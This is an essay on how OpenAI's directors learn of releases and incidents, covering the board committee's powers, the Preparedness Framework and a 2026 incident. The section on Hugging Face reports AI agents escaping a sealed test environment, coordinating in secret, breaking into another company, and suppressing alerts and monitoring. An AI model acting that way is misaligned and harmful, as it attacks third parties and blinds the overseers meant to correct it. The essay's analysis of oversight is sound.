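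Urgent repairs need different timing. If OpenAI had been required to give several days' notice before changing GPT-4o's instructions late on that Sunday night, a harmful version would have stayed in use longer. The company should be free to make the repair at once and write to the directors the same day.

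## Would today's rules have told the directors in time?

OpenAI's current rules would probably have told some directors about GPT-4 before its public release, but not about Microsoft's test in India. They might not have told anyone on the board about ChatGPT. The directors have much more power over releases than they had in 2022, and OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that they will keep it. Its promises to keep the directors informed are weaker, and most of the information still comes from the company's leadership, who may not have it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own AI agents had attacked another company.

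### The power to stop a release

OpenAI's nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. It controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation, a business with a public mission written into its charter. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plans for just over a year and agreed not to object in return for commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

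The most important rules concern the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that OpenAI set up in 2024. It remains a committee of the Foundation, not of the company. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has met the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. In 2022, no published rule gave the outside directors a part in any particular launch.

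California's memorandum also provides that the committee will have an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, under a contract between the Foundation and the company. Taken literally, that is stronger than a power to stop a release, because a release could not start until the committee agreed. But the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring, complained in an audit of the commitments that OpenAI had also not explained how it defines "safety and security". The memorandum's own definition includes whatever the committee's members do in that role, so a director could not use it to show that a particular launch should have gone to the committee.

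### What the directors hear

The committee can halt both models and AI systems, but the briefings that OpenAI promised it in 2024 cover only "major model releases". ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent spend a user's money, gave an existing product a new ability. The committee could therefore presumably halt it, but the leadership could decide in good faith that the launch did not require a briefing.

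The committee's chair has a second source of information. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company regularly sends its directors, and anything more it sends them about AI safety. He could therefore learn about a launch from a discussion of revenue or of a partner, even if nobody had thought of it as a safety matter. But if Sam Altman tells the company's directors nothing about a launch, Kolter is not entitled to hear about it either.

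The memorandum also sets no deadline for telling directors about a release. By contrast, California's attorney general must get at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation agrees to move either organisation's headquarters out of the state. OpenAI and the state wrote a precise notice rule for changes of control, mission and headquarters location, so they could clearly have written one for launches.

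The directors have a much stronger right to ask for information. The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees without charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs for its mission, the Foundation's board decides. Nathan Labenz, the outside tester who warned a director about GPT-4 in 2022, found that she had not used the model. A director in her position today could insist on trying the model or ask for an engineer to explain the test results.

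Overseeing the company still takes time. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee consists of part-time directors, and by September 2026 there was no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them with oversight, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony worried the campaigners. The question was about research staff, so he may only have answered clumsily, but his answer does not suggest that the Foundation has a team tracking the company's release schedule.

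Most of the information also passes through the leadership before it reaches the directors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on the most dangerous abilities a model might have. Under this policy, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the directors' committee oversees the decision. The people who know most about an unresolved objection therefore advise the executives whose launch it might delay.

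| Rule | Who hears | From whom | About what | When | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's role, announced in 2024 | The committee | Company leadership | Safety evaluations of major model releases | Before release, by implication | The committee and the full board can delay the release |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Company leadership, overseen by the committee | Safety Advisory Group | The safeguards a model needs | Before deployment | Leadership accepts or rejects the advice |
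| Commitments to the two states, October 2025 | The committee's chair | The company | What its own directors receive | No deadline | The committee can halt the release |

OpenAI added more detail on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes at length in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI's most advanced models now go through three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees outside that environment, and release to customers. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the directors' committee oversees them. The second stage is useful for directors because a model that employees are using for daily work is probably on its way to the public. But a committee could oversee the reviews by reading a summary every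 few months, without hearing about each decision.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the directors hear about some releases beforehand. He told the jury in May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, that its questions had caused delays, and that nobody had resisted. The committee must have known about these models before they came out. It also seems to ask for evidence instead of accepting a spoken assurance, as Helen Toner did when she caught the error about the GPT-4 approvals. Kolter did not name the models or give his reasons in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, so it is hard to tell how small a release would have to be to escape the committee's attention.

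### ChatGPT under the current rules

If OpenAI were launching the original ChatGPT under today's rules, but with only what it knew and expected in November 2022, its leadership would have to decide whether a free chatbot was a "major model release". The chatbot ran on a version of a model that developers had already used for eight months. An executive who expected little of it could honestly answer no, and the committee would then get no briefing.

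Under the Preparedness Framework, the directors would probably still have learned of ChatGPT only after its launch. The framework requires extra safeguards before the release of a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability, and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was almost certainly far below it. The three-stage process might have covered the launch, because giving the public a system that only developers and staff had used looks like a move to the last stage. But OpenAI designed that process for its most advanced models, and by November 2022 its most advanced model was GPT-4, which had finished training, not GPT-3.5.

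The last place the directors could have learned about ChatGPT is the company's own board. In September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on that board. If ChatGPT had come up at one of its meetings, almost all of them would have heard about it there, and Kolter could have too. The overlap helps news pass quickly between the two boards, but only if management tells at least one of them.

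So the current rules would probably not have required anyone to tell the directors about ChatGPT in advance. Altman might well tell them anyway, after years of criticism for not doing so. Directors who heard about it could also do more than in 2022, since the committee could halt the launch or ask for changes. But whether they heard would still depend on whether he thought it worth mentioning.

### GPT-4 in India under the current rules

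GPT-4 would be much harder to overlook. It was OpenAI's most capable model, so the leadership would have to brief the committee on its safety evaluations before a release. But it is hard to say when the release began, because OpenAI shared the model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022 and launched it publicly in March 2023. If the briefing is due before a partner first gets a model, the directors would have heard several months before the test in India. If it is due only before OpenAI's own launch, the briefing could have come roughly four months after Deepa Gupta complained about the chatbot on Microsoft's forum.

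Even an early briefing would have been about GPT-4, not Microsoft's plans for it. The committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is not one of them. The directors could have refused to let OpenAI hand over the model, or required Microsoft to get consent before any public test as a condition of the handover. They couldn't have ordered Microsoft to stop a test already under way. The committee therefore has the most power over a partner before the handover, when the partner may not yet have decided what to do with the model.

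OpenAI also has better ways of detecting trouble than it had in 2022. According to 日本時事新聞, it monitors its most advanced models in nearly all uses inside and outside the company. After a public release, it looks for users who are trying to carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or copy the model, and for models that misbehave on their own. But a chatbot that insulted Gupta might not have set off an alert, and monitoring conversations would not reveal that Microsoft had skipped a review.

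OpenAI now lets any employee propose that it disclose a safety incident, so the employee who reportedly told a director about the Indian test could today also propose making it public. If people disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is an improvement for the public, but if OpenAI published the incident without first telling the board, the directors would read about it at the same time as everybody else. Someone might also argue that a partner's failure to get a review is not a failure of OpenAI's own safeguards.

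The committee would probably have known about GPT-4 in time to set conditions, but nothing would have required Microsoft or OpenAI to tell it about the test. Today's rules might have helped more with the disputed GPT-4 approvals, because a chief executive has less opportunity to misreport another panel's decision if the committee itself reviews the model before release. Kolter's testimony also suggests that the committee's members ask for data.

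### What governments and the public hear

OpenAI now has several duties to report to governments, which are easy to mistake for duties to inform directors. California's SB 53 requires risk summaries. Under the 2025 memorandum, senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general every three months, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet him twice a year. The Foundation must also warn him before it materially changes the Safety and Security Committee's authority. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

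A state official could learn about a risk from any of these before an outside director did. The reports may still help directors indirectly, because a company that has written a risk assessment for the state can easily send the board a copy. The members of the Mission and Strategy Committee also have a reason to inform themselves before they meet the attorney general. But Kolter, the committee's chair, is not a party to the memorandum. If OpenAI broke it by keeping him uninformed, the dispute would be between OpenAI and the state, and a court in San Francisco would resolve it.

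OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. That criticism is mostly right, but the new framework also covers some internal use, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. Something close to that happened in July 2026. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The campaigners object that the state can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but not for breaking a promise that appears only in the broader Preparedness Framework.

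The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, deals more directly with the board's own work. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already had a board committee, so that provision may change little there. Microsoft, which ran the test in India, was not one of the six.

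The accord's call for outside scrutiny may matter more to OpenAI's directors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four organisations OpenAI named in November to examine its models and safeguards. METR, which tests AI systems, will assess how well OpenAI's largest training run of one kind is aligned and monitored. Apollo Research will use flagged behaviour and records of earlier interventions to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The assessors can see source code and unfinished models, and can talk to the engineers who build them.

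A director could use the assessors' findings to check what the leadership has said, which nobody on the board could easily do in 2022. But Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and a published report may come out after a release. It would be more useful if the assessors could write directly to the Safety and Security Committee about serious concerns.

### The attack on Hugging Face

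In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not a launch, because OpenAI had not released the main model involved and did not plan to, but it affected people outside the company and is a useful test of how quickly bad news reaches OpenAI's directors. Staff could have told them something at several earlier points.

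| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the committee could have asked, if told |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised message board | How they were able to communicate |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required" | Why it was safe to continue |
| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident | Whether the agents had caused the crash |
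| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | What had changed since the crash |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | Whether OpenAI's agents could be responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models had done it | How to prevent another attack |

The dates come mostly from Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's report and presentations. The campaigners wrote in September that they did not know whether OpenAI had told the committee about its earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI had said only that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. So at least some directors were involved in the response, but it is unclear when they first heard.

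A rule about new models or products would not have helped, because OpenAI was not launching anything. Boeing's settlement after the two 737 MAX crashes contains a more relevant rule. It requires management to report significant safety incidents to directors within 24 hours where practicable. If OpenAI had followed the same rule and treated the security response that began on 5 July as such an incident, the committee would have heard by 6 July, one day before OpenAI resumed its evaluations and five days before the attack began. A director might have asked whether anyone was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors for this had not been running on these evaluations.

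The word "significant" would have caused trouble, though. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board in May but did not understand its importance, and in June they thought the evaluation could continue. People who don't think a problem is serious enough to stop a test are unlikely to think it serious enough to tell the directors. The same difficulty arose with ChatGPT. The start of a formal security response is a better trigger because it is a recorded fact, but staff may also open one for an ordinary computer fault, and directors who heard about every one would soon stop reading the reports.

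On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued both the Foundation and the company, saying that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. His office has also accused OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations, as reported by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If that is true, the 2025 memorandum's promise of regular meetings and timely information has not worked as the state hoped.

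None of these allegations has gone to trial. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Not For Private Gain partly supports him, noting that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained access to other organisations' systems, but it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

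OpenAI reacted faster the next time. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. No board could act that quickly, and directors should not try to. But OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Eleven days is long enough for a committee to meet, ask what went wrong and decide whether it is satisfied with the plan to restart.

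Directors depend on quick detection because the company cannot tell them about an incident it has missed. According to the Associated Press's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents hid an incident this way, an honest chief executive could unknowingly give the board false assurance that all was well.

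### Astra and the unfinished rules

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the new model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at this level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The committee's oversight of those safeguards should therefore have begun well before the launch. Kolter's examples don't show how that oversight went, because he testified in May and the two delays he described almost certainly concerned earlier models.

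The committee also had no finished standard to apply. When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, it didn't specify which safeguards a Critical model would need, and planned to add them before any model reached that level. It had not done so when it announced Astra's rating, according to Not For Private Gain. In August it had said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile responded to the danger by pausing some of its work and tightening its controls. But even a part-time director could have used a written list to see whether any safeguards were missing. Without one, a director who asked whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient would have had to rely on the judgement of the people who had just designed them.

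The April 2025 framework also predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release that meets the thresholds. OpenAI confirmed that power to both states six months later. An employee who read only the framework could conclude that the leadership has the last word.

The commitments required a second director besides Kolter to serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board by late October 2026, but in early September OpenAI had not yet named one. The Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on AI alignment from 2017 to 2021, is joining its board. His appointment would meet the requirement if he stays off the company's board. Taylor said that Christiano's experience would strengthen the committee's work. Christiano would know better than most directors what to ask about a new model, but he could ask only if he knew the model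 existed.

A proposal OpenAI published in late September could help. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The aim is to work towards "safety cases", written arguments backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI is still writing the framework. If it routinely sends the documents to the Safety and Security Committee, the directors will know about a major model while it is still in training, and will have a written account to compare with what the chief executive tells them.
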